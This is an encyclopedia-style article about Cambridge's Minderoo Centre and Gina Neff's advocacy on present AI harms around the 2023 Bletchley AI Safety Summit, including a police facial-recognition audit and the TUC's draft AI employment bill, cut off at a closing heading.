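# The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy on present AI harms and existential risk

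## The centre and the dispute over AI risk before the 2023 summit

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy is a research group at the University of Cambridge that studies how digital technologies, and the companies that own them, affect democracy, work and the environment. The sociologist Gina Neff has led the centre since 2021. In 2023 she took part in a public argument over whether governments should give priority to the extreme dangers that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems might pose, up to human extinction, or to the damage that systems already in use do to workers and citizens. The argument intensified that year because the UK government called an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November and focused it on the most advanced models.

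### Origins of the centre

John Naughton, the technology columnist of the *Observer*, says he and the literary scholar Steven Connor founded the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in 2020 with five years of funding from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. It was based at Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), where Naughton had already co-directed projects on conspiracy theories and on technology and democracy. The centre launched publicly in September 2021, and its *Annual report 2021-2022* (2022) lists a core team of eight. The foundation renewed its support in July 2026, according to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026).

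Minderoo originally funded the centre as part of a network of university programmes in Australia, Britain and the United States. The University of Western Australia's *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges* (2020) gives the aim of their joint project as "challenging the current ordering of technology and power". At Cambridge, the programme covered public understanding of technology, the future of work, the environmental effects of digital systems, and trust and accountability in the industry. The University of Cambridge's *The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) at CRASSH* also mentions plans to train journalists with the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Economist*. AI was one of several technologies in these plans, and the founders were not responding to any debate about human extinction.

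Neff came from the University of Oxford, where she was Professor of Technology and Society. When her appointment was announced on 23 September 2021, she said that big technology businesses had gained power at unprecedented speed and had become "a major threat to both our democracies and our planet" (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre*, 2021). She also spoke of campaigning for fundamental change, so the centre had a political purpose as well as a scholarly one. She saw concentrated corporate power as the danger well before the arguments of 2023.

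### Who gains and who pays

Her research explains much of this outlook. For *Venture Labor* (2012), she studied people who worked for New York internet companies during the late-1990s boom. Many had left well-paid jobs for stock options and were unemployed a year later. According to Penguin Random House's summary of *Venture Labor*, companies gained flexibility while employees lost security. The evidence included accounts from 54 employees. In a review of the book, *Gina Neff, Venture Labor*, Sherman (2014) notes that workers who had come to see risk as a personal choice often blamed themselves, rather than the market or the industry, when the jobs disappeared.

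In *AI @ Work*, Neff, McGrath and Prakash (2020) asked a similar question about AI. They analysed more than 400 news, academic and industry reports from January 2019 to May 2020, looking for the gap between what AI products were supposed to do and what happened in workplaces. One case was Engineer.ai, an Indian start-up that advertised software able to build most of an app in about an hour. Human engineers were doing the work out of sight, and the company hoped the AI label would attract investors. In another case, nurses in Thai clinics used a Google system to screen diabetic patients for eye disease. Google's engineers had trained it on high-quality images and could report 90% accuracy in the laboratory. In the clinics, it rejected many of the pictures that nurses took quickly and in poor light, and the nurses had to deal with the rejections.

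These cases show how the burdens of a system can shift from its maker to the people who work with it. Neff and colleagues sought out reports of difficulty and failure, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

Neff did not treat the harm as inevitable either. In *The Effects of AI on the Working Lives of Women*, a report for UNESCO, the OECD and the Inter-American Development Bank, Collett, Neff and Gouvea Gomes (2022) found both risks and opportunities in automated hiring and workplace monitoring, and warned that the research was still incomplete. The OECD's summary, *AI must not make women's working lives worse* (2022), includes the example of software that scores how employees deal with customers. If the standard rewards assertiveness, which men have more often learned to display, men may score higher. According to the same summary, well-designed job-search tools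 might reduce discrimination. Neff asks who designs such systems, whose data they use, and who has to answer for the result.

### Four terms

*Present harms* are damage that AI systems already in use do to people. Biased hiring is a standard example. Amazon built a recruitment tool that learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and abandoned it after finding that it discriminated against women. Most commentators blamed the data. Neff and colleagues also pointed to a design decision. According to some Amazon engineers, the tool reduced a hundred applications to five by giving applicants one to five stars, like products in the online shop, which meant someone had decided that a crude score was good enough to reject the other 95.

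*Catastrophic risk* is the possibility of very large-scale harm short of extinction, such as a biological attack planned with help from AI. *Existential risk* is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, illustrated existential risk in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* by asking whether superintelligent aliens with internet access could devise a succession of deadly viruses and find a way to have them made. He argued that if nobody can prove this impossible, it is prudent to treat a machine of equal ability as a threat. A biological attack could therefore be either kind of risk, depending on whether humanity could recover.

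In 2023, the UK government used the term *frontier AI* for general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Besides any future risks, these models can cause present harms, for instance when a chatbot gives a user false medical information.

### The extinction statement and its critics

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and public alarm rose quickly. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, as Goudarzi (2023) recounted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

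More than 350 people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Signatories from outside the industry included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, and specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons. Many signatories had no company to protect, which counts against the common criticism that the statement was a corporate manoeuvre, though it may have served some companies' interests.

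The signatories argued for preparing early. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and argued that institutions should be ready before the danger arrives. Nuclear weapons offered a precedent for international cooperation. Thomas, who did not speak for the center, argued that people can counter threats from current systems as they develop, whereas threats from future systems might appear much more suddenly. This may be the best argument for starting early. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought human-level AI was some way off but still wanted planning to begin at once because international negotiations are slow.

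People could hold this view and still care about present harms. The Center for AI Safety wrote in the same release that it was crucial to address the negative effects people were already feeling. According to its preamble, the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* was a single short sentence because experts found it hard to voice their worst fears, and a short text would let them see how many others shared those fears.

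Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at Bath, complained that the signatories of the brief statement had not explained how AI would kill eight billion people, and thought it was their job to do so. Without that explanation, it is hard to judge how likely this outcome is, or to know which law or safeguard would make it less likely.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two AI researchers, made the fullest case against the statement. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. In their view, if the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres. If the signatories instead thought that runaway AI depended on some unpredictable scientific advance, harms already under way should take priority. They added that a person using AI recklessly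 or maliciously could do great damage long before any system could do so on its own. They also suspected that the regulations proposed by industry leaders would entrench those leaders' power.

The dilemma does not cover every position. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at a few per cent, at an unknown date, can consistently favour preparation without wanting every data centre closed tomorrow. An advance that nobody can predict might also come soon. The objection has more force against the executives, who were building the technology they warned about. The two sides partly agreed about corporate motives. Thomas, who took the extinction risk seriously, told people to watch for "anti-competitive special pleading". Lazar and colleagues wanted extreme risks to remain part of the conversation without dominating it.

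Other critics went further, arguing that attention to existential risk reduces the attention, law-making or money that present harms receive. This has become known as the distraction argument. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, listed systems in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that researchers had found to be inaccurate and prejudiced, and said that looking for risks that might never exist drew attention away from these systems. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, worried about the erosion of democracy. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, made the most developed version of the argument. She said that describing AI itself as the danger held the machine accountable instead of the people and companies who build it, just as governments were drafting their rules.

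Aitken makes two claims, which need different kinds of support. The first, about responsibility, is persuasive wherever a company can use its product's autonomy as an excuse, though a law against recklessly developing dangerous models would also hold people accountable. The second is causal, that talk of extinction leaves less room for other issues. The critics offered no measurements to support this in May 2023, but researchers have since gathered evidence on the question. Neff was not among the ten academics the Science Media Centre quoted, and these critics were not speaking for her.

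Cambridge houses both Neff's centre, which emphasises present harms, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose researchers work on threats that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Cambridge in America has also announced a university Institute for Technology and Humanity to study both the benefits of new technology and its existential risks.

### The government's agenda

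Lazar and colleagues noted that 10 Downing Street had already invoked extinction risk by the time the statement appeared. This was a change of tone from a white paper that March, in which ministers promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" and to leave AI to existing regulators, according to GIXtools' *UK government outlines five objectives for AI Safety Summit*. In June the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit during a visit to Washington.

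On 4 September the UK government set out what the meeting was for. It would concentrate on risks that the most powerful systems create or make significantly worse, and officials gave as their example the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity. They published five objectives:

1. a common understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of why action is necessary;
2. a process for continuing international collaboration on frontier AI safety, including support for national and international frameworks;
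3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. possible areas for joint safety research, such as evaluating what models can do and developing new standards for governance;
5. a demonstration of how safe development would allow people around the world to use AI for good.

The list does not include the word "extinction", and the biosecurity example concerns catastrophic risk, so ministers had not simply adopted the May statement as policy. But the list also omits jobs, discrimination and redress.

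The omission was deliberate. The UK government wrote in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on 25 September, that other risks were best handled through existing international processes and each country's domestic ones, and that the summit should not duplicate them. In Britain, the domestic process was the work announced in the white paper. This division of labour was reasonable, since the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe were all working on AI. But it relied on regulators to protect people in Britain, and they had been given no new AI law to enforce. In the weeks before the summit, Neff argued publicly that the agenda had left out the questions most people cared about.

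## Neff's criticism of the Bletchley summit and her part in the AI Fringe

In an interview with the *Guardian* around the start of September 2023, Neff welcomed the summit and asked for attention to "people's realities, not the science fiction of the future". This dismissive phrase is the closest she came that autumn to the distraction argument. It implies that present harms and future risks compete for attention, but not that future risks had already drawn attention away from present harms.

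Neff also had a stake in who would be invited to the summit. In early September, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of 48 British unions, launched a taskforce to draft a bill on AI and employment. Neff co-chaired the taskforce's committee with Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, according to The Canary's *Workers and employers are crying out for certainty* (2023). HRreview reported that the taskforce wanted workers' groups and the voluntary sector to attend the summit alongside employers and business groups.

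### The Royal Society panel

A week before the summit, Neff began a daily account of the events around it on the centre's website. In *AI Safety Summit Diary*, Neff (2023) recounts joining officials and senior scientists at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on Wednesday 25 October to identify the risks AI could pose across scientific fields. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, sat at her table.

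The Royal Society also held a red-teaming workshop that afternoon, in which graduate students deliberately attacked large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to find their weaknesses. They tested how well the models' guardrails prevented disinformation about climate change and COVID-19. Neff gave no results. Stefanie Felsberger, a researcher at the Minderoo Centre, observed the workshop. Her attendance shows the centre taking an interest in safety testing, which many people associate with the other side of the dispute.

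In the evening Neff spoke on a public panel at the Royal Society. She argued that companies could use AI to build the infrastructure monopolies of the future, and asked who would gain from them. "Those are questions that aren't on the table at the summit," she said, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. She warned that a few firms with advanced AI might come to dictate the terms of the economy. She added that people were interested in AI because it was remaking economies and societies.

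The complaint about "speculative risks" came from another panellist, Ben Brooks, head of policy at Stability AI, which makes generative AI models. Brooks said that the emphasis on frontier models narrowed attention to a small group of such risks and ignored many more immediate ones. Computer Weekly attributed to the panel as a whole the view that existential risk was taking the focus away from harms already happening. The remarks quoted from Neff are about the topics missing from Bletchley and don't show that she shared this view, since someone could agree with all of them and still think that extinction deserved a summit.

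Brooks worked for a developer but shared Neff's worry about competition, pointing out that the digital economy already had one search engine and three or four cloud providers. His remarks also complicate the idea that industry wanted to talk about the distant future and its critics about the present. Other speakers raised the employment rights of the people who label data for AI companies.

Neff's point about monopoly followed from her earlier work on who gains from technology and who carries its risks. Her claim about why the public was interested may have been right, but it had less support, and she cited no survey on the panel.

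### Sunak's speech and her response

Neff returned to the Royal Society the next day to hear Rishi Sunak explain his plans. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak quoted the extinction statement from May in full. He then said that losing control of AI was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting because the consequences would be extremely serious if it did, and because many of the leading developers were giving the warning.

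He proposed to learn more before making laws. The government had put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI and would now set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, since only the companies building them were doing so. He also wanted an international panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of the science. But Britain would not "rush to regulate", because it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood.

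That reasoning is more convincing for models that do not yet exist than for recruitment software or workplace monitoring. Researchers, including Neff, had been describing the problems with hiring and monitoring tools for years, and a government could legislate on them without knowing what a future model might do.

Her own response was friendlier. In her entry for 26 October, Neff wrote that it was great to hear from the Prime Minister, and that the summit would "create a framework for those discussions to begin". She argued that safety was more than a technical problem, and that Britain would benefit from AI only if people trusted it. This would take better skills, stronger regulators and legislation suited to the new problems. As an example, she mentioned tax breaks for investment in AI skills, from the centre's latest policy brief. She wrote that such policies were not up for discussion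 at Bletchley, but that they were the ones people cared about.

Neff had criticized the summit the night before for leaving out monopoly, and she now criticized it for leaving out skills, regulators and law. She used the phrase "on the table" both times, but she was making separate claims about different omissions, and the summit's documents bear on each claim differently.

The BBC broadcast Neff's argument that day on the *Six O'Clock News* and Radio 4, and she discussed the summit with Jane Garvey on Times Radio. In the evening she joined the mathematician Hannah Fry on the BBC's daily news podcast (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, *BBC Newscast*, 2023).

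### The AI Fringe

From Monday 30 October, Neff spent much of her time at the AI Fringe, a week of public events meant to widen the discussion beyond frontier models. Milltown Partners, a communications and policy consultancy, ran it. Most of the talks were at the British Library in London, with other events around the city and the country. According to Smith (2023), in *AI Fringe*, the organisers ran it completely independently of the summit. They wanted to bring together industry, civil society and academia, and to include communities often left out of such discussions.

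The Fringe was independent of the government but not of the AI industry. The law firm Clifford Chance writes in *The UK AI Safety Summit and Fringe* (2023) that it helped to arrange the week alongside Google DeepMind, the AI company Faculty, the Alan Turing Institute and the Partnership on AI. Google DeepMind also attended the summit itself as a developer of frontier AI. The firm does not say who paid for the Fringe or how much.

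The programme nevertheless gave plenty of time to the subjects that Neff found missing at Bletchley, with sessions on bias, democracy, work and access to justice. On 2 November, officials from the communications, financial and data protection regulators appeared with a director from the Competition and Markets Authority, according to the DRCF (2023), the forum through which the four bodies coordinate. The Fringe's organisers could arrange public discussion of competition, but they had no power to commit a government to anything.

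Neff attended the first day with colleagues from Responsible AI UK, a national research programme whose strategy group she led. In her entry for that day, she reported a discussion about whether AI would widen inequalities. Linda Bonyo, the founder of Lawyers Hub, described her journey to get into Britain for the event and asked about the 10,000 other African lawyers who could not get a visa. At another session, Neff's Responsible AI UK colleagues presented what they had heard in consultations around the country. Neff noted, partly as a criticism of her own field, that conversations about responsible AI risked ignoring the concerns of regional economies.

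Responsible AI UK later helped edit the AI Fringe's report, together with the Ada Lovelace Institute, the campaign group Connected by Data, Faculty and Milltown Partners. The report has separate chapters for academia, civil society, industry and the People's Panel on AI, a group of members of the public. Three of the panel's members spoke at an event hosted by Connected by Data in March 2024. According to the host's account (Connected by Data, 2024), participants thought the panel's deliberations were still affecting policy discussions.

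Neff gave her clearest praise of the summit on Tuesday 31 October, when the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation asked her whether it was a good starting point. Writing about the interview, she said that the summit helped to bring research together and do "important horizon scanning of the safety concerns at an international level". Horizon scanning, the systematic search for dangers that have not yet arrived, was part of what the summit's organisers had set out to do. She also agreed with Sunak that governments had to engage all the leading AI powers, which in practice included China. In the same entry, she praised a new doctoral programme in AI safety led from the University of York.

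Industry or government hosted several of the week's social events. On Monday, Neff went to a dinner at Guildhall hosted by the City of London and the government's science and technology department. On Tuesday evening, she went to a party at Google DeepMind's headquarters, where James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave speeches. On Thursday, Google DeepMind's head of policy and a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures invited her to a small dinner for people working on AI policy. The guests included Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Nothing in her diary suggests that the invitations changed her views, and on Wednesday she went on national radio and repeated her criticism of the summit.

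### The letter to the Prime Minister

A much harsher attack on the summit, an open letter to Sunak, appeared on the day the Fringe opened. The TUC, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated it, and more than 100 organisations and individuals signed. They called the summit "a missed opportunity" and a closed event, "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. In the full text, published by the TUC, they gave examples of harms people were already suffering: an algorithm sacking a worker, a lender profiling an applicant by postcode, police relying on discredited predictions of crime. They also argued that dealing with these problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks, which would mean that governments need not choose between the two.

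Neff had connections with the organisers. Bell, her co-chair on the taskforce, spoke to the press about the letter, and Neff talked with Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data at the Fringe two days later. But the TUC does not name Neff or her centre among the main signatories. Neither does Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*, though it names another Cambridge academic, the machine learning professor Neil Lawrence. The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* mentions "academics at the University of Cambridge" without identifying them. These sources name only some of the signatories, so Neff may have signed, but the letter's language should not be attributed to her either way.

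The letter's complaint about exclusion was partly right. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of organisations attending, includes no trade unions. But it has 46 entries under academia and civil society, compared with about 40 companies and industry bodies. The first group includes the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, both known for work on present harms, and two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. A count of invitations is weak evidence of who set the agenda, but the claim in the organisers' press release that the summit was "dominated by Big Tech" is difficult to support from the guest list alone.

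Critics admitted to the summit made a similar case while it was under way. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* acknowledged that the possible harms of frontier models might have prompted the meeting, but pointed to systems that already influenced workers' pay, access to benefits and medical diagnoses.

### The two days of the summit

Neff almost certainly did not go to Bletchley Park. The official attendee list includes neither the Minderoo Centre nor the University of Cambridge, although it does include Responsible AI UK. According to her diary, she was in London throughout 1 November and in London and Cambridge on 2 November. Before the summit, she wrote that approaches combining the social and the technical would be well represented because the social scientists Alondra Nelson and Genevieve Bell would be there. The signatories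 of the letter to Sunak were much less satisfied with who was going.

Neff began the first morning on Radio 4's *Woman's Hour*, discussing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse with Emma Hardy of the Internet Watch Foundation. She wrote afterwards that AI had enabled many more people to make such images, and called this "the democratisation of harms online". She also asked what safety would look like through a feminist lens. Her example was a series of workshops, associated with her former student Julia Slupska, in which participants defined their own cybersecurity threats and then made changes to protect themselves. The workshops started from people's fears, whereas officials at Bletchley had started from a model's capabilities and asked what could go wrong.

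Later that day she moderated "Where the Future is Now", the opening session of a programme on work that the Institute for the Future of Work ran with Warwick Business School as part of the Fringe. Her panel included an economist, a former head of the government's Office for AI, and Wilson Wong of the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development. They discussed what researchers knew about automation in the British labour market and where regulation fell short. In her account, Neff emphasised that the gains from AI were unevenly distributed and could worsen existing inequalities.

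Neff then went to the radio station LBC, where Andrew Marr had just interviewed Paul Scully, the minister for technology. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), she told Marr that most people's concerns were not being discussed, "from building digital skills to how we work with powerful AI tools". She said most people's questions were about how AI was affecting their information, jobs and communities now. Marr replied that she had given him a "prickle of optimism" about the future of AI regulation.

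On the second day Neff joined a panel at the British Library on AI and the future of work, with speakers from the Equality and Human Rights Commission and elsewhere. Wong described people and companies wondering whether all of this was up to them. Neff took up this point in her diary, writing that without meaningful regulation the risks of frontier models became "a burden on 'us'". Here she treated frontier models as part of the same discussion, with real risks that somebody had to be responsible for. She then went to Cambridge by train to be inducted as a fellow of Magdalene College, and returned to London for the dinner with Google DeepMind.

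Neff's last entry, about a meeting of British and Indian researchers on 3 November, was again conciliatory. She thanked the Royal Society for its work before and during the summit and wrote that connecting people was central to responsible, trustworthy and safe AI. She does not call existential risk a distraction in any of the seven entries, in Computer Weekly's quotations from her, or in the centre's account of the LBC interview. In the entries, she mentions an "existential threat" once, among several risks that had caught the public's attention, and passes no judgement on it.

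### Her criticism and the summit's documents

The government's paper on the risks of frontier AI, published within a day of Neff's Royal Society panel, covered disruption to labour markets and the possibility that AI would concentrate market power. Computer Weekly reported that the paper would set the terms of discussion at Bletchley. Neff's claim that monopoly and jobs "aren't on the table" was therefore too strong if taken literally, though she may not have seen the paper when she spoke.

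However, officials could describe a risk without proposing to do anything about it, and neither subject appeared in the five objectives that the government had published in September. Sunak did promise that the new institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, which shows that the government was not concerned only with extinction. But an institute that tests models for bias can do little for an applicant whom a hiring system has already rejected, who needs an explanation and somebody with the power to correct the decision. Sunak also mentioned skills in the speech, as a matter for Britain's own education reforms.

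The Bletchley Declaration is the best test of this criticism because it records what the governments agreed, and it gives present harms more attention than the summit's critics alone would suggest. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it on 1 November. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they recognised that AI was already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They listed fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the matters to address, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

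The specific commitments come later in the text and concern frontier AI. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of its risks and to support an international network of researchers on frontier safety. They also agreed to develop policies in response to those risks, including more openness from developers, better evaluations and tools for safety testing. For the wider range of risks, they agreed to cooperate through existing international forums and other initiatives. They made no commitment on workers' rights or on market concentration, which Neff had complained about on 25 October.

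In the declaration, the governments said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying disinformation. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the declaration is not about extinction. Existential risk did come up in the meetings. According to a roundtable summary quoted by Clifford Chance, participants concluded that current models posed no such risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. They thought a pause in some parts of frontier development might be suitable. The letter to Sunak therefore described one of the summit's topics as if it were the only one.

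Neff's narrower criticism is better supported, because the governments named many of the harms she cared about but reserved their new commitments for frontier models. Her praise was also accurate, since a shared understanding of emerging risks was the first item on their agenda. Britain would have to rely on its own regulators and Parliament for employment, skills and redress, and the centre had already begun directing its proposals to them.

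## The centre's proposals for AI already in use, 2022 to 2026

### The audit of police facial recognition

On 27 October 2022, a year before Bletchley, the centre published an audit that measured facial recognition in British policing against a written standard. Evani Radiya-Dixit, a visiting fellow whom Neff supervised, carried out the audit. The software compares an image of someone's face with a watchlist, and a wrong match can lead officers to stop an innocent person. Radiya-Dixit said this had happened to many people in 2017, when London's Metropolitan Police tested the technology at a Black Caribbean festival.

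She designed the audit for people outside the police, such as regulators and campaign groups. Its questions came from legislation, court judgments and official guidance, and she took comments from more than 30 people in universities, government, civil society and police organisations. According to the transcript of the launch, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022), the scorecard has four parts:

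- whether the force complies with human rights, data protection and equality law;
- how accurate the software is, including for different groups of people;
- how it affects officers' decisions, what training they receive, and who answers for any harm;
- what oversight the force accepts from independent experts, civil society and the public.

Radiya-Dixit applied the scorecard to three police trials, all of which failed it: South Wales Police's trial of live facial recognition between 2017 and 2019, the Metropolitan Police's between 2016 and 2019, and a phone app that South Wales officers tried from December 2021 to March 2022.

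South Wales Police had used live facial recognition at a peaceful protest, and its watchlist included people who had been arrested but not convicted. The ethics body overseeing its trials had no independent experts in human rights or data protection. The Metropolitan Police had checked its software for racial and gender bias but published neither the results nor demographic data on the resulting arrests. This is evidence of secrecy rather than discrimination, but it still seems fair to count it as a failure, because nobody outside the force could find out whether the system was biased.

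The audit combines legal duties with ethical standards that the centre selected, so a force could obey the law and still fail. Its verdict on the South Wales live trial has outside support, because the Court of Appeal had already ruled the trial unlawful. Radiya-Dixit acknowledged that police practice had improved, according to Biometric Update's *‘Minimum ethical and legal standards’ urged for UK facial recognition*. Fraser Sampson, the government's commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the audit at the launch but said that critics still confronted police with statistics four or five years old. He agreed that removing bias from an algorithm would not stop officers using it in a biased way, and wanted ethics committees to be able to halt a deployment.

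The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022) supported a ban on police use in public spaces. Three failures cannot show that every deployment would fail, so the case for a ban also depended on the claim that existing law was too weak to protect people. Someone who accepted that claim might still prefer a new statute with strict conditions to a ban. Nour Haider of Privacy International, a campaign group, said the technology could become commonplace and spread to other countries even if British forces earned perfect scores, which is a reason to doubt that such a statute would be enough.

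### The generative AI brief

The centre's October 2023 policy brief, *Generative AI*, was far more favourable to the technology. In it, Glenster and Gilbert (2023) asked how Britain could become more productive with systems such as ChatGPT. Ann Kristin Glenster advised the centre on technology law, and Sam Gilbert was a researcher at Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy. Neff co-signed the foreword, and the example of tax breaks she gave before the summit came from this brief.

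Glenster and Gilbert thought generative AI would matter about as much as the web. But they advised against Britain trying to lead the world in building foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other companies build products on. Training one took thousands of chips at around $10,000 each, and none of the three big American cloud companies had suitable clusters in Britain. British venture capital came to $31 billion in 2022, compared with $235 billion in the United States. Free models such as Meta's Llama 2 might also push prices down, leaving little profit for a latecomer. They recommended helping ordinary businesses apply existing models through tax credits, prizes for useful applications and changes to what schools and universities taught.

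Glenster and Gilbert wanted legislation partly for the same economic reason, since businesses and the public would reject tools they did not trust. Ministers had given regulators five non-binding principles to apply, including fairness and accountability, but Glenster and Gilbert called them "so vague as to be nearly vacuous". They proposed an AI Bill that would put an ethical framework into law and forbid uses that could seriously threaten human safety or violate fundamental ethical rules, for example in running critical infrastructure. Their proposal was also somewhat vague, since they did not say which other uses the bill should forbid. Because a bill would take a long time to pass, they asked the government to give regulators more capacity in the meantime and set up a central AI office to coordinate them.

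On existential risk, Glenster and Gilbert acknowledged the debate about superintelligence but wrote that they "do not enter into it here", partly because the government's Frontier AI Taskforce already dealt with AI safety extensively. They focused on productivity "while not negating the importance of AI safety", and listed AI safety products among the things British companies might develop. They also set aside the research on bias and injustice, taking it as given that all AI should be responsible AI.

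The centre worked on AI already in use as part of a division of labour, much as ministers left employment off the Bletchley agenda because other bodies were dealing with it. It did not treat extinction as a fantasy or a distraction in these proposals.

### The draft employment bill

The TUC's taskforce on AI and employment provided detail that the brief lacked. When the centre announced it in September 2023, Neff said that AI safety "isn't just a challenge for the future", because employers and workers were already facing these problems (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy). She applied the term "safety" to the workplace two months before an AI Safety Summit devoted to frontier models.

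The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024) describes the bill as "co-produced" by the TUC, the centre and the AI Law Consultancy at Cloisters, a barristers' chambers. The TUC's *The AI Bill project* gives the centre a smaller role. The barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters drafted the text with colleagues, while the centre helped with administration and Neff co-chaired the advisory committee. The committee included unions, cross-party MPs, the technology trade body techUK and the professional body for human resources. It met three times between September 2023 and February 2024, and the lawyers revised the bill after each meeting.

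The TUC also states that the bill's policy is its own, and not that of the other organisations unless they say so. Neff was prepared to help bring the bill about, but she might therefore not have chosen every clause.

The TUC published Allen and Masters (2024), *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, on 18 April 2024. Most of the bill's duties apply when an employer uses AI in a "high-risk" decision, meaning one that could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker, employee or jobseeker. Decisions about recruitment, pay, working hours, discipline and dismissal all count as high-risk unless the employer can prove otherwise. These duties apply whether the system makes the decision or only supports it, so a company could not avoid them by having a manager approve each result. Simple, low-impact automation, such as filtering a spreadsheet, falls outside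 the definition.

Glenster and Gilbert had wanted to forbid the uses they called high-risk, but the employment bill mostly allows high-risk decisions, with conditions. The main exception is emotion recognition, which the bill defines as using biometric data, such as facial images, to infer a person's attention, emotions or intentions. Employers could not use it in high-risk decisions likely to be detrimental to someone. The centre said the bill banned the technology at work "outright", but clause 21 would still allow uses that harm nobody.

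### A rejected applicant

Suppose a company with 500 staff buys a system that scores job applications, and it rejects a woman who has applied to manage a warehouse.

The company would have had duties before she applied. Under clause 14, it could not use the system until it had assessed the risks in writing. The assessment would have to cover the data, the logic behind the scores, how the company would monitor accuracy, and the dangers to people's rights, and the company would have to repeat it at least every 12 months. Clause 15 would require the company to share the assessment with its workers and listen to their concerns at least a month before it started using the system. Jobseekers would have no part in this consultation, although a recruitment system affects them most. They could check a register of the company's AI systems under clause 16, but the company would have three months to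 add a new system, so an early applicant might not find it listed.

Once she knew about the decision, she would have three months to ask for an explanation under clause 17. The company would normally have 28 days to give her a free written explanation that she could readily understand and that addressed how the decision affected her personally. It could refuse if an explanation was not "reasonably practicable". Allen and Masters give the example of a man who never saw an advertisement for a nursing job because an AI tool chose which of more than a million people would see it. The employer would not have to find out why the tool left him out. The warehouse applicant has a better claim, since she applied directly and the company has her score, but a company that had bought a system it could not interpret might still try to use the exception.

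Under clause 18, she would also have six months from learning of the decision to ask for a human to reconsider it. The reviewer must have suitable training, be able to discuss the reasons with her, and have the power to change the result. That power matters most, because a reviewer who can only repeat the score could not help her. She would be wise to request the explanation first, since the company no longer has to provide one after the review. The clause does not require the company to keep the job open while she waits.

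If the company ignored her, she could go to an employment tribunal within six months, and the company would have to prove that it had complied. Allen and Masters note that each side in a tribunal ordinarily pays its own costs, whoever wins, which reduces the risk of bringing a claim. The tribunal could award compensation, including for injury to feelings, and recommend changes for the company to make within a year. The drafters left the maximum award blank, so it is unclear how much the threat of a claim would have worried a large employer.

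She might also suspect that the system marked women down, as Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool did. Under existing equality law, she would first have to produce facts suggesting discrimination, which is hard when she cannot see how the system works. Clause 29 would make the company prove that neither its staff nor the system had discriminated. If it could not, she would normally win.

However, the company would have a defence if it had not built or modified the system, had audited it for discrimination before using it, and had put safeguards in place afterwards and monitored them. In one of the drafters' examples, a woman says that a system keeps assigning her to inferior projects because of her sex, and her employer cannot explain its choices. The employer wins because it did the audit. The rejected applicant could lose in the same way, even if the system had treated her unfairly, although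 she might still have a claim against the supplier. The drafters accepted this outcome to give employers a reason to audit the systems they buy.

### Cost and burden for employers

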